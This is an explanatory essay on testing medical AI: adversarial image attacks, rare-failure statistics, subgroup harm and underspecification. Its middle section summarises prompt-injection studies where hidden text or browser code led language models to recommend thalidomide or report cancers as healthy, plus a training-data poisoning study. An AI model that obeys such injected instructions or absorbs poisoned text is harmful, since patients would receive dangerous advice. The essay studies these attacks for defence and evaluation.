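Here δ is the attacker's change and ε is the limit on its size. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) set ε at 4/255 in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, so each pixel's brightness could change by at most four steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The worst-case loss is always at least as large as the ordinary loss on the same input, because the attacker can choose to make no change (δ = 0), but the mathematics sets no limit on how much larger it can be.

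A simple model shows why the gap can be so wide. Suppose a program computes a score by multiplying each pixel's brightness by either w or −w and adding up the results. A 256-by-256 image has n = 65,536 pixels. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by εw√n, or 256εw. An attacker who knows which pixels are multiplied by w and which by −w can move every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, so nothing cancels and the score shifts by εwn, or 65,536εw. That is 256 times as far as with random noise, for the same change per pixel.

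Real image models are more complicated than this, but Finlayson and colleagues report that researchers generally trace adversarial examples to the parts of a model that behave in this linear way. They add that these examples make up only a small fraction of possible images. A trial includes plenty of ordinary scanner noise, but that noise will almost never produce an adversarial example by chance.

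Mouton and colleagues tested a model trained in the usual way to classify small microscope images of tissue. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 88.6% on ordinary images and practically zero under attack. Another of their experiments helps to explain the difference. They altered images until a first model misread them, labelled each image with that model's wrong answer, and trained a second model on the mislabelled set. To a specialist, the altered images would have looked unchanged but wrongly labelled. The second model still classified 59.2% of the original tissue images correctly, where guessing would give 11%. It must have learned from faint patterns that people cannot see and that an attacker can easily reverse. Those patterns predict the right answer in ordinary images, so a model that relies on them will do better on average.

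#### One failure in a million

Suppose a system fails badly on one in every million inputs that occur in ordinary use. The chance that a trial of 100,000 patients includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

An attacker who knows how to produce such an input will meet the failure every time.

A trial in which no such failure occurs is therefore almost no evidence that the flaw is absent. If a regulator thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a flaw like this, that result should lower the chance only to 47.5%, because about nine in ten such trials would have no failures even if the flaw existed. By the rule of three, the result would also be compatible with a flaw thirty times as common.

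Even a trial of ten million patients would not solve the problem. Researchers would see about ten failures and correctly report a rate of one in a million. That rate would reassure ordinary patients, but it would not measure how often the system fails when someone tries to make it fail. And if the failing input is a pattern of pixels that no scanner produces, it never occurs in ordinary use, so no trial of any size will include it.

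### Altered medical images

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues attacked three models that they had built to resemble the best published systems of the time. Before the attacks, the models were 91.0% accurate at detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, 94.9% at detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and 87.6% at detecting melanoma in photographs of skin. With full access to the models, the researchers altered the images in ways people could not see, and accuracy fell to 0% on all three tasks. When they worked out the alterations on a separately trained model instead, accuracy was 0.01% for retinas, 15.1% for X-rays and 37.9% for skin.

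The researchers also tested visible patches, using pieces of real images as a control. Pasting in a piece of a real image left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%, while a patch computed to cause errors reduced it to below 1%. Covering part of the picture therefore explains only a little of the loss of accuracy.

The team expected fraud to be the main motive. They described a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required an AI to confirm each diagnosis before paying, such a doctor could alter borderline images until the AI confirmed the diagnosis, and an expert reviewing them later would have trouble detecting the changes. In their example from drug development, an AI measures tumours on the scans that decide a cancer trial. A company could alter those scans and all but guarantee a good result on that endpoint,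 so the trial would be only as trustworthy as the AI is resistant to attack.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) took the argument to a wider audience with *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, published in *Science*. According to a US government summary of the article, they suggested that regulators should assess resistance to adversarial attacks when reviewing medical devices that use machine learning.

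In the mammogram experiment by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, the program changed what the image showed. It inserted cancerous-looking tissue into 319 clear mammograms that the model had read correctly, and the model then raised false alarms on 209 of them. A radiologist may catch an attack that uses invisible noise, because the AI's answer will not match what the image shows, but has no such check when the attack has removed the tumour from the image.

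The model scored 0.82 at separating cancer from non-cancer in real images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on the altered images when an image with its cancer removed counted as clear. So the model classified the altered images rather well, and a perfect reader would have given the same "wrong" diagnoses. A more robust model would not fix this, but a hospital could protect itself by preventing anyone from changing an image between the scanner and the reader.

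Training radiologists to spot the fakes had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues showed the five readers 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side and then tested them again. Two improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced spotted only 27% of the fakes, down from 44%. One of the two who improved also recognised only 49% of the real images as real, down from 65%.

### Attacks on medical language models

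Recent work has moved from attacks on images to attacks on text. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, which an attacker can exploit. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as input that the model should treat as data but treats as instructions.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models on 12 scripted conversations in which a patient asks a chatbot for treatment. Each model went through each conversation three times with hidden text that pushed it towards an unsuitable drug, and three times without. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with the hidden text and in 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the 108 conversations with the hidden text, the unsafe recommendation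 persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. A trial with no attacker would include only conversations without the hidden text.

The team then tried a refined attack on three models that were flagships in October 2025, using the case of a pregnant woman with nausea. The simulated attacker had planted code in the user's browser that altered her message before it reached the model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of them recommended it without the attack. With so few attempts, five successes would still fit a true success rate as low as 55%, but even that rate would be alarming for thalidomide. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the small models, had refused to recommend the drug in all three attempts in the main experiment. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is newer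 and larger, recommended it under the refined attack, so a refusal under one attack is weak evidence that a model will refuse under another.

Attackers can also hide instructions inside pictures. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, gave four models images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and made 594 attempts to have the models report healthy tissue. Some of the instructions were printed too faintly or too small for a person to notice easily. The models missed 17% to 41% of the cancers without the hidden instructions, already too many for clinical use, and 57% to 92% with them. The researchers tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical instructions cut successful attacks on it from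 64.8% to 27.8%.

#### False details in the notes

Models can also fail without hidden instructions. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how six models respond to made-up medical details. According to HealthDay, each of the 300 queries contained one such detail, such as a fictitious blood test or symptom. The models accepted the detail and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. A short warning in the prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best performer, Omar and colleagues report a drop from 53% to 23%.

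The researchers call this an adversarial attack, but a tired doctor could produce the same input by mistyping the name of a test. A large trial would include some of these mistakes, but at their natural rate and mixed in with everything else that affects patients. Planting 300 errors shows directly how the models respond to them.

#### False text in the training data

An attacker can also poison a model's training data by publishing falsehoods that the model later learns from, long before any patient is involved. According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested this by replacing 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests of language ability did not change.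 The researchers also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though nearly one in five of its alarms was false.

Unlike a hidden pixel pattern, a poisoned model might harm patients whom nobody has targeted, so an outcome trial could in principle detect the damage. But the poisoning would have to cause enough additional bad outcomes to stand out from those with other causes. An attacker would also get another chance to poison the model each time it is retrained on new text after the trial.

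Performing well on ordinary tasks does not seem to protect a model from misuse either. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a multicentre study, compared seven language models on diagnosis and medical record analysis. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o did best, but all seven models were substantially vulnerable when the researchers tried to get them to write medical disinformation.

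### Whether anyone would do this in a hospital

A hospital manager might object that none of this could happen on a closed network, where images go from the scanner to the archive to the AI and strangers have no access. The manager might add that anyone who did break in could do more harm by shutting the whole system down. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard research centre where two contributors to the *Science* article worked, itself wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild".

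Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that the actions by doctors that the *Science* article called attacks look surprisingly like the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes. A doctor who adjusts an input until the insurer's software approves a treatment may be cheating, or may be getting a patient care the software wrongly refused. In the second case, defences that stop the adjustment could do more harm than good.

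The most systematic criticism comes from Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*. They reviewed 33 studies that tested medical language models on difficult inputs and judged that only 11 imitated something a clinician might plausibly ask. They considered 19 implausible, 15 of them because the tests relied on deception. Those 15 include the studies by Clusmann and Omar and what appears to be an earlier version of Lee's.

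This finding is weaker than it looks, because Chang and colleagues classed a study as implausible if its main test relied on adversarial intent. They assumed that nobody in a clinic tries to deceive the system, so their count cannot be evidence for that. Their criticism does apply to studies that present an attack's success rate as if it described everyday use. They want both kinds of test and call them complementary.

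The assumption of honest users is hard to defend for American medicine as a whole. *SoK* cites a US Department of Justice case against 193 defendants, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. A closed network does not protect against people who are entitled to use it, and the network is not fully closed either. Clusmann and colleagues note that patients bring scans from outside clinics, sometimes on an unprotected disc, and that hospitals will probably send data to an outside company that runs the model. A malicious browser extension on one staff member's computer could alter a prompt before it reaches that company.

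Shared models increase the risk of attack. Finlayson and colleagues noted that the most successful medical image systems were adapted from a few publicly available networks, so an attacker could practise on a copy. Many hospitals may now use the same commercial language model, and an attack that works at one hospital could work at the others.

The fraud cases show that some insiders have both the motive and the access, but those defendants did not need to fool an AI. Sending a false bill is much easier than altering an image. Finlayson and colleagues partly explain why someone might alter an image anyway. Retinas and X-rays are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a doctor who submits someone else's scan, while an altered scan still matches the patient. This advantage matters only once an AI's output decides who gets paid, so the threat depends heavily on how a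 hospital or insurer uses the system. Users have a reason to attack an AI that approves their claims. In a screening programme like MASAI's, it is hard to see who would profit from lowering a woman's score, although doing so could prevent a second reader from checking her scan.

Even an unlikely attack may be worth testing for if it is easy to defend against. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that scanners could store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, so that anyone could later check whether the image had changed. They also noted that this would not catch a doctor who sticks a specially designed patch on the camera lens, because the patch alters the image before the camera records it and the fingerprint will still match.

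### From success rates to harm

The number of patients whom attackers will injure depends on three quantities:

P(injury) = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × P(injury, given success)

An adversarial test measures only how often an attack makes the software give bad advice. Whether that advice then harms anyone depends on doctors and patients, who may ignore it, just as the clinical officers in the Penda trial often ignored good advice. How often attacks happen depends on attackers, so no experiment on the software can measure it.

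In Lee and colleagues' conversations, an attack raised the rate of unsafe advice from 3.7% to 94.4%. If attackers reached one in every 1,000 conversations, a million conversations would include about 900 extra cases of unsafe advice, on top of the 37,000 that would have occurred anyway. Attackers would need to reach about one conversation in 25 to cause as much unsafe advice as the models' ordinary errors. This comparison is rough because the 3.7% comes from only four cases in deliberately risky scenarios. It also counts all unsafe advice equally, although an attacker can aim for the most dangerous kind. Still, a hospital with a limited budget could reasonably work on the ordinary errors first.

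The past frequency of attacks is also a poor guide to their future frequency. Unlike the rate of a rare disease, which will probably be similar next year, the rate of attacks can jump as soon as somebody finds a profitable one. A hospital that has never seen an attack still knows little about how many to expect once its insurer starts paying claims based on the AI's output.

### Artificial changes and natural ones

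Adversarial tests would be more useful if they also predicted how well a system performs after ordinary changes, such as a new scanner or a different group of patients. A developer could then attack the model in the laboratory instead of collecting images from every clinic.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this idea on 204 models that sort everyday photographs, under 213 test conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general quality. A model that falls from 90% accuracy on familiar photographs to 76% on new ones still beats a model that falls from 80% to 75%, although it has lost far more. They therefore defined effective robustness as

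ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new photographs that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same acc₁. A positive ρ means that the model copes with the change better than its general quality would predict.

Taori and colleagues then checked whether models that resisted artificial changes also had a high ρ on a freshly collected set of photographs. The correlation was −0.05, practically zero, for resistance to attacks, and 0.24 for resistance to artificial blur, noise and simulated weather. There were exceptions, such as models trained to resist attacks, which gave steadier answers across nearly identical video frames, with an average ρ of 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos. But these models had lost so much general accuracy that they got 8.5 percentage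 points fewer of the difficult frames right than similar models without that training. Despite these results, Taori and colleagues did not want anyone to give up adversarial research, since they regard attacks as a real security problem in their own right.

A later study seems to contradict them, though its results varied widely by condition. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label each part of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared performance on artificially degraded images with performance on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The overall correlation was 0.76, and they concluded that artificial changes are a reliable substitute for real ones. But while artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.87), artificial fog predicted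 performance in real fog poorly (0.35), and artificial changes in brightness predicted performance at night poorly (0.27).

The two studies also measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw performance, and better models tend to do better on both sets of images. Taori and colleagues removed that effect before looking for a correlation. Artificial tests may therefore help a buyer pick the better of two models without showing whether either will still perform well under a particular change.

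Results on medical images are more encouraging but incomplete. When Mouton and colleagues trained models to resist attacks, accuracy on ordinary tissue images fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, but accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded ones rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. They found the same pattern on most of their five datasets, though not on the chest X-rays for pneumonia. However, all the degradation was artificial, and the images were only 32 pixels square. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* combined training on attacks with training on varied images, and reported better resistance to both attacks and distribution shift than six other methods on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound. Because the method trains for both, its success does not show that resistance to one brings resistance to the other, so a hospital replacing its scanners still needs to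 test the AI on images from the new ones.

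## How average benefit can hide harm to a subgroup

A trial's average treatment effect is a weighted sum of the effects on the groups of people who took part. If group 1 makes up a share f₁ of the patients and the AI changes their average outcome by τ₁, and so on for the other groups, then

average treatment effect = f₁τ₁ + f₂τ₂ + …

Suppose an AI leads to 5 more good outcomes per 1,000 patients in a group that makes up 90% of a trial, and 10 fewer per 1,000 in the other 10%. The researchers will correctly report an average gain of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5 good outcomes per 1,000 patients. If a health service then uses the AI on 250,000 people a year with the same mix of patients, there will be 875 more good outcomes a year overall, with 1,125 more in the large group and 250 fewer in the small one.

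Even a well-run trial would mislead a hospital with a different mix of patients. If more than a third of the hospital's patients belonged to the small group, the AI would do more harm than good there.

### How large a trial must be to find the difference

Researchers can look for this kind of harm by estimating the AI's effect in each group and testing whether the two estimates differ. The difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction, is harder to measure than the average effect. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) shows how much harder it is.

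Let a trial have N patients, half of them with the AI, and let σ² be the variance of their outcomes. Each arm has N/2 patients, so the variance of the estimated average effect is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

If the smaller group has a share f of the patients, it contains fN people, and the variance of its estimated effect is 4σ²/(fN). For everyone else the variance is 4σ²/((1 − f)N). When researchers subtract one estimate from the other, the variances add up:

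4σ²/(fN) + 4σ²/((1 − f)N) = (4σ²/N) × 1/(f(1 − f))

So a trial needs 1/(f(1 − f)) times as many patients to measure the difference as precisely as the average effect. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, the estimate has to be twice as precise, which increases the number of patients by another factor of four.

| Smaller group's share | Sample needed if the difference equals the average effect | Sample needed if it is half as large |
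|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 20% | 6 times | 25 times |
| 10% | 11 times | 44 times |
| 5% | 21 times | 84 times |

*Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) found that a trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has 29% power to detect a difference in effect of the same size between two equally large groups. Power falls to 10% for a difference half as large, according to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The few estimates that reach significance in that case average more than three times the true difference, because only a large overestimate can pass the test.

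The table does not settle whether a trial would notice harm, because a small group can only be worse off if the difference is larger than the average effect. The required sample also shrinks with the square of the difference:

sample needed, relative to the average = 1/(f(1 − f)) × (average effect / difference)²

In the example with 5 gained and 10 lost, the difference is 15 per 1,000, more than four times the average of 3.5. The formula gives 11.1 × (3.5/15)², about 0.6. A trial large enough to detect the average gain would therefore probably detect this difference too, as long as the researchers recorded who belonged to the small group and compared it with the rest.

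Milder harm is easier to miss. If the small group loses 2 good outcomes per 1,000 and everyone else gains 4.1, the average gain is still about 3.5, but detecting the difference between the groups takes nearly four times as many patients as detecting the average gain. A trial with 80% power to detect the average gain would detect the difference about three times in ten.

Many trials are also too small to detect even the average effect. If 2% of patients have a bad outcome without the AI, a trial needs about 23,000 patients per arm to detect a reduction of 3.5 per 1,000. The Penda trial had about 4,700 per arm. A trial of that size would detect even the larger harm of 10 per 1,000 as a significant difference only about three times in ten, and clustering would lower the odds further.

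Researchers can improve their chances of detecting harm to a small group by recruiting a fixed quota from each group. Reichmann and colleagues found that quotas kept power at the planned level, whereas a trial that left the mix to chance lost power if the small group turned out rarer than expected. But quotas may force a trial to turn patients away once a group is full, which delays the trial and can make the overall result less representative.

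When a trial of ordinary size finds no significant difference between groups, it provides very little evidence that there is none. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that tests for such differences can give "a false sense of consistency", which is a reason not to rely on the Penda trial's clinic-by-clinic results.

### The multiple-comparison problem

Researchers who don't know which group an AI might harm will want to check many. If none of the groups really differ, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

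The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 comparisons must then reach p < 0.0025. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it nearly doubles the number of patients needed to detect a real difference with 80% power. Checking more groups therefore makes it harder to confirm harm in any one of them.

Researchers often test an AI's effect in each group separately and report that it works in one but not in the other. This produces many more false alarms, where the groups seem to differ but don't, than testing the difference between them directly. If a trial with 80% power is split into two equal halves and the AI helps both equally, each half has about 51% power, so about half of such trials will show a significant benefit in exactly one half. In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes,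 Whitley and colleagues (2001) simulated many kinds of trial. When the treatment effect was the same in both groups, direct tests of the difference raised a false alarm 5% of the time, and separate tests did so 7% to 66% of the time. They recommend choosing the groups before collecting data, testing the difference directly, and treating most subgroup findings as hypotheses for another study.

### A kidney alert with no average effect

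Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that hospital doctors often overlook. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up alert for it on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The alert appeared when creatinine, a waste product in the blood, had risen by 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week. It used this fixed rule rather than machine learning, but like many AI tools, it warned doctors and left them to decide what to do.

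On average the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. Death rates alone were also similar in the two groups overall, but not at every type of hospital.

| | Patients | Died, with alert | Died, without alert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 7.9% | 9.0% | −1.0 points |
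| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% | +7.0 points |
| All six | 6,030 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 0.0 points |

In the overall average, a fall of one percentage point in the death rate among 87% of the patients cancels out a rise of seven points among the other 13%. If the alert caused that rise, it led to about 27 deaths in a trial that found no average effect on deaths.

The usual checks would not have revealed this. The researchers had planned subgroup analyses by age, sex, race, type of admission and intensive care, and the alert's effect was similar in all of them. An independent board reviewed the data four times during the trial but did not break the results down by hospital.

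#### How far to trust the finding

Several facts suggest the harm was real. Before the alert went live at either of the two hospitals where deaths later rose, Wilson and colleagues had added a test for differences between hospitals to their plan. Patients without the alert at those two hospitals died at the same rate as similar patients had two years earlier, so the comparison group's death rate was not unusually low. The alert's effect on deaths also differed between the two types of hospital (p = 0.001).

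However, the researchers decided to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and someone who checks them all will probably find a striking difference. A Bonferroni correction for 31 comparisons raises the p-value for deaths from 0.001 to about 0.03, and the one for the primary endpoint from 0.006 to about 0.19. The correction is harsh, because the splits overlap and few of them correspond to anything a doctor would recognise, but it shows that 0.001 overstates the evidence.

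Adjusting for differences between patients also reduced the relative risk of death at the non-teaching hospitals from 1.82 to 1.58. Wilson and colleagues could not find a cause. Doctors ordered more intravenous fluids when they saw the alert, but neither the fluids, the drugs patients received, nor the number of other alerts explained the deaths.

Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" and say it is too early to blame the lack of teaching. They also write that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to enrol patients without consent, "proved incorrect". The first statement is more cautious and fits the evidence better. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that a 2015 trial of a kidney alert found more dialysis among patients on surgical wards. In the 2021 trial, surgical and medical patients fared about equally, so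 the earlier subgroup warning did not recur.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths but less worsening of kidney injury. This result is also an average, so it cannot show whether the alert is dangerous at some hospitals. A small hospital without trainee doctors could reasonably leave the alert off until someone runs a trial to find out, since it would give up little proven benefit.

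### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Wilson and colleagues could compare hospitals because they knew which hospital each patient was in. A hidden subgroup, by contrast, is a set of cases with a high error rate that no recorded label identifies. For example, a cancer detector may perform well overall but consistently miss one rare, aggressive type of tumour, and nobody will notice if every tumour in the test data is just labelled "cancer".

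In 2020, Oakden-Rayner, one of the three writers who compared AI with acetaminophen, and other colleagues described this problem and named it hidden stratification. They tried several ways of finding such groups in medical images. Specialists can list the types of case that might matter and label the test images accordingly, but this is slow and finds only what the specialists think of. They can also look for patterns in a model's mistakes. Or a program can sort the images into clusters of similar ones, and researchers can check the error rate in each cluster.

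Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) developed the clustering approach further in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and ran each image through CLIP, a general-purpose image model that gives similar-looking images similar lists of numbers. A clustering program used those numbers and the heart model's scores to define 15 groups. The researchers then measured the heart model's performance in each group on 22,281 X-rays that the program had not used to define the groups.

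| | Groups from recorded labels | Groups from clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |

In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Sorting patients by sex alone or weight alone had not revealed the problem. A hospital that knew about it could send these patients' X-rays straight to a specialist.

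Some of the spread comes from the way the program formed the groups. In the least accurate group, the model labeled almost every X-ray positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly labeled only 2% of the normal ones. Because the program used the model's scores, it could gather high-scoring images together, and any such group will show this pattern. The share of patients with enlarged hearts also ranged from 8% to 61% across the groups, which by itself affects accuracy. Only one of the 15 groups differed significantly from the rest in how well the model ranked sick patients above healthy ones, a measure that does not depend on a decision threshold.

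To check that clustering can find hidden subgroups, Bissoto and colleagues added artificial lines and hospital tags to some X-rays. The clustering separated the four combinations of marks without any information about them, though the researchers had made the marks strongly predictive of disease. In the unaltered X-rays, many patients in one of the groups where the model did worst had pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its accuracy on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so the gain may be due to chance.

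The subgroups that clustering finds can change with the model used. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a similar model trained on medical material, the gaps in performance were about as large, but the groups were different and more often related to lung disease. Some groups could not be described using any of the recorded information. A doctor cannot easily act on a warning about such a group, but a hospital could still have specialists check the X-rays that fall into it.

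Researchers cannot measure an AI's effect on a hidden subgroup in an outcome trial, because they need labels showing which patients belong to the subgroup before they can compare the two arms within it. They could store the trial's images, cluster them afterwards and compare the arms within each cluster. But each cluster would contain few patients, and testing 15 clusters would create the multiple-comparison problem again.

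Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *DuetMoE* that a group's strong average can hide poor predictions for some of its members, just as a trial's average can hide harm to a group.

### Rankings that change with the data

Hospitals with limited time may want to rank patient groups by risk and investigate the highest-risk ones first. Bonsu (2026) tested a ranking method in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*. The method compares two models that predict which intensive care patients will die. A group gets a high score if many of its patients die and the models differ a lot in how well they predict those deaths. Bonsu chose 158 groups in advance and used records from more than 200 hospitals.

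The ranking did not hold up when Bonsu checked it against another part of the data. The correlation between the groups' order in the first part and the size of the gap between the two models in the second was 0.032, practically zero. This was not an exact replication, because the first ranking took death rates into account and the second did not. It also concerned disagreement between two models rather than harm to patients. Still, Bonsu concludes that the order depends on how the data are split, and that a high rank should be treated as a reason to investigate a group, not as a conclusion about it.

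Many of the groups were too small to test reliably. Three quarters of those defined by a single trait, such as age, had enough patients, compared with 31% of those that combined two traits and none of those that combined three. The group with the highest score, heart patients aged 80 or over, was too small even with 581 patients. In simulations with 25 patients per group and no real gap, the method still reported a gap 61% of the time. None of the 158 groups met Bonsu's full standard for high priority, but this is weak evidence that all were safe, because most had so few patients.

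### A sample large enough to compare ethnic groups

Researchers can overcome some of these problems by planning a study around the groups. People with diabetes in England have their retinas photographed regularly, because the disease can damage the blood vessels there and cause blindness. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial AI systems on these photographs. The researchers calculated that they would need 200,000 screening visits to measure detection of the rarest and most serious grade of damage about equally precisely in White, Black and south Asian patients. They analysed 201,438 visits in north-east London, of which 1,978 involved that grade.

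The results for serious disease were reassuring. The eight systems detected between 95.8% and 99.8% of cases in the two most severe grades, and each system's detection rate typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. Gaps of up to seven points appeared among older patients, whose disease human graders also missed more often.

The gaps between subgroups were wider when the researchers counted every case that needed referral, including milder ones. One system, DRISTi 2.0, caught 91.0% of these cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients. Another, MONA, caught 90.2% in people under 30 but 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. The samples were so large that chance cannot explain these differences. The paper's summary reports "equitable performance across population subgroups", which is reasonable for severe disease but too broad to cover the milder cases the systems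 would also have to detect.

False alarm rates also varied. Among patients who did not need referral, a system called EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients and 35.8% of White patients. In the system's intended use, a flag sends the photographs to a human grader rather than sending the patient to hospital, so the extra false alarms would mostly take up graders' time. If a clinic used the same system to refer patients directly, Black patients would be more likely than White patients to make unnecessary hospital visits.

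Rudnicka and colleagues could study so many people because they needed no control group and no follow-up. They ran all eight systems on photographs the screening programme already had, and compared the answers with the human graders' final decisions. An outcome trial would have had to assign patients to screening with or without each system and then wait to see who lost their sight. Without those steps, the study could measure how accurately the systems read photographs but not whether patients kept their sight.

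### Equal accuracy and equal benefit

An AI can be equally accurate in two groups and still help only one of them. Suppose it raises both the sensitivity and the false positive rate of a screening programme. The average benefit per person in a group is roughly

π × Δs × b − (1 − π) × Δa × h

where π is the share of the group with the disease, Δs is the rise in sensitivity, b is the benefit of finding one more case, Δa is the rise in the false positive rate and h is the harm of one false alarm.

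Suppose an AI raises sensitivity by 10 percentage points and the false positive rate by 2 points in two groups, and that finding one case is worth as much as avoiding 20 false alarms. In a group where 5% have the disease, the AI finds 10 more cases per 2,000 people and causes 38 more false alarms, which is clearly worthwhile because 10 cases are worth 200 false alarms. In a group where 0.5% have the disease, it finds only one more case per 2,000 people and causes about 40 more false alarms, so it does more harm than good. An accuracy test by group would show no difference between the two.

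The benefit of finding a case can also vary. A patient who cannot get to a hospital for treatment gains little from an early diagnosis. The kidney alert may be an example of equal accuracy with unequal results. It applied the same creatinine rule everywhere, and only 11 of the 6,030 patients were wrongly identified as having a kidney injury, all because of laboratory errors. If the extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals were not due to chance, they were caused by what happened after the alert appeared.

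Researchers can also measure accuracy against the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, and healthier White patients could get priority over them for extra care.

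Testing the program's cost predictions separately by race would not have uncovered the unfairness, because those predictions were accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with patients' illnesses. An outcome trial with spending as its primary endpoint could have missed it for the same reason.

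## Why a good trial result does not show what the model has learned

A program can predict the right thing, unlike the one Obermeyer and colleagues examined, and still go wrong by finding its answers in a way nobody intended. Suppose every X-ray of a sick patient in a hospital's archive comes from a portable machine that prints a tag in the corner, and every X-ray of a healthy patient comes from a fixed machine that prints no tag. One program learns to recognise the disease and another learns to recognise the tag. Both get every test image right. A randomised trial at that hospital would also give both programs the same result, however many patients took part, as long as sick patients were still X-rayed on the portable machine and healthy patients on the fixed one. The programs would differ only if a patient were X-rayed on the other machine, such as a healthy patient on the portable one.

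This is underspecification, where many different models fit the same test data equally well but behave differently on other data. The tag is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to the condition.

### Equal scores from different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google drew wide attention to the problem in 2020 with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the model's random starting point. Copies of a model for diabetic eye disease scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. Copies of a skin disease model also performed about equally well overall, but their performance differed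 more within individual skin types.

The developers could not tell from the ordinary test which copy would work best with a new camera. A trial of one copy would not have shown how well the others would work either. If a company retrains its model after a trial, even on the same data, it may sell a model that relies on different cues from the one tested.

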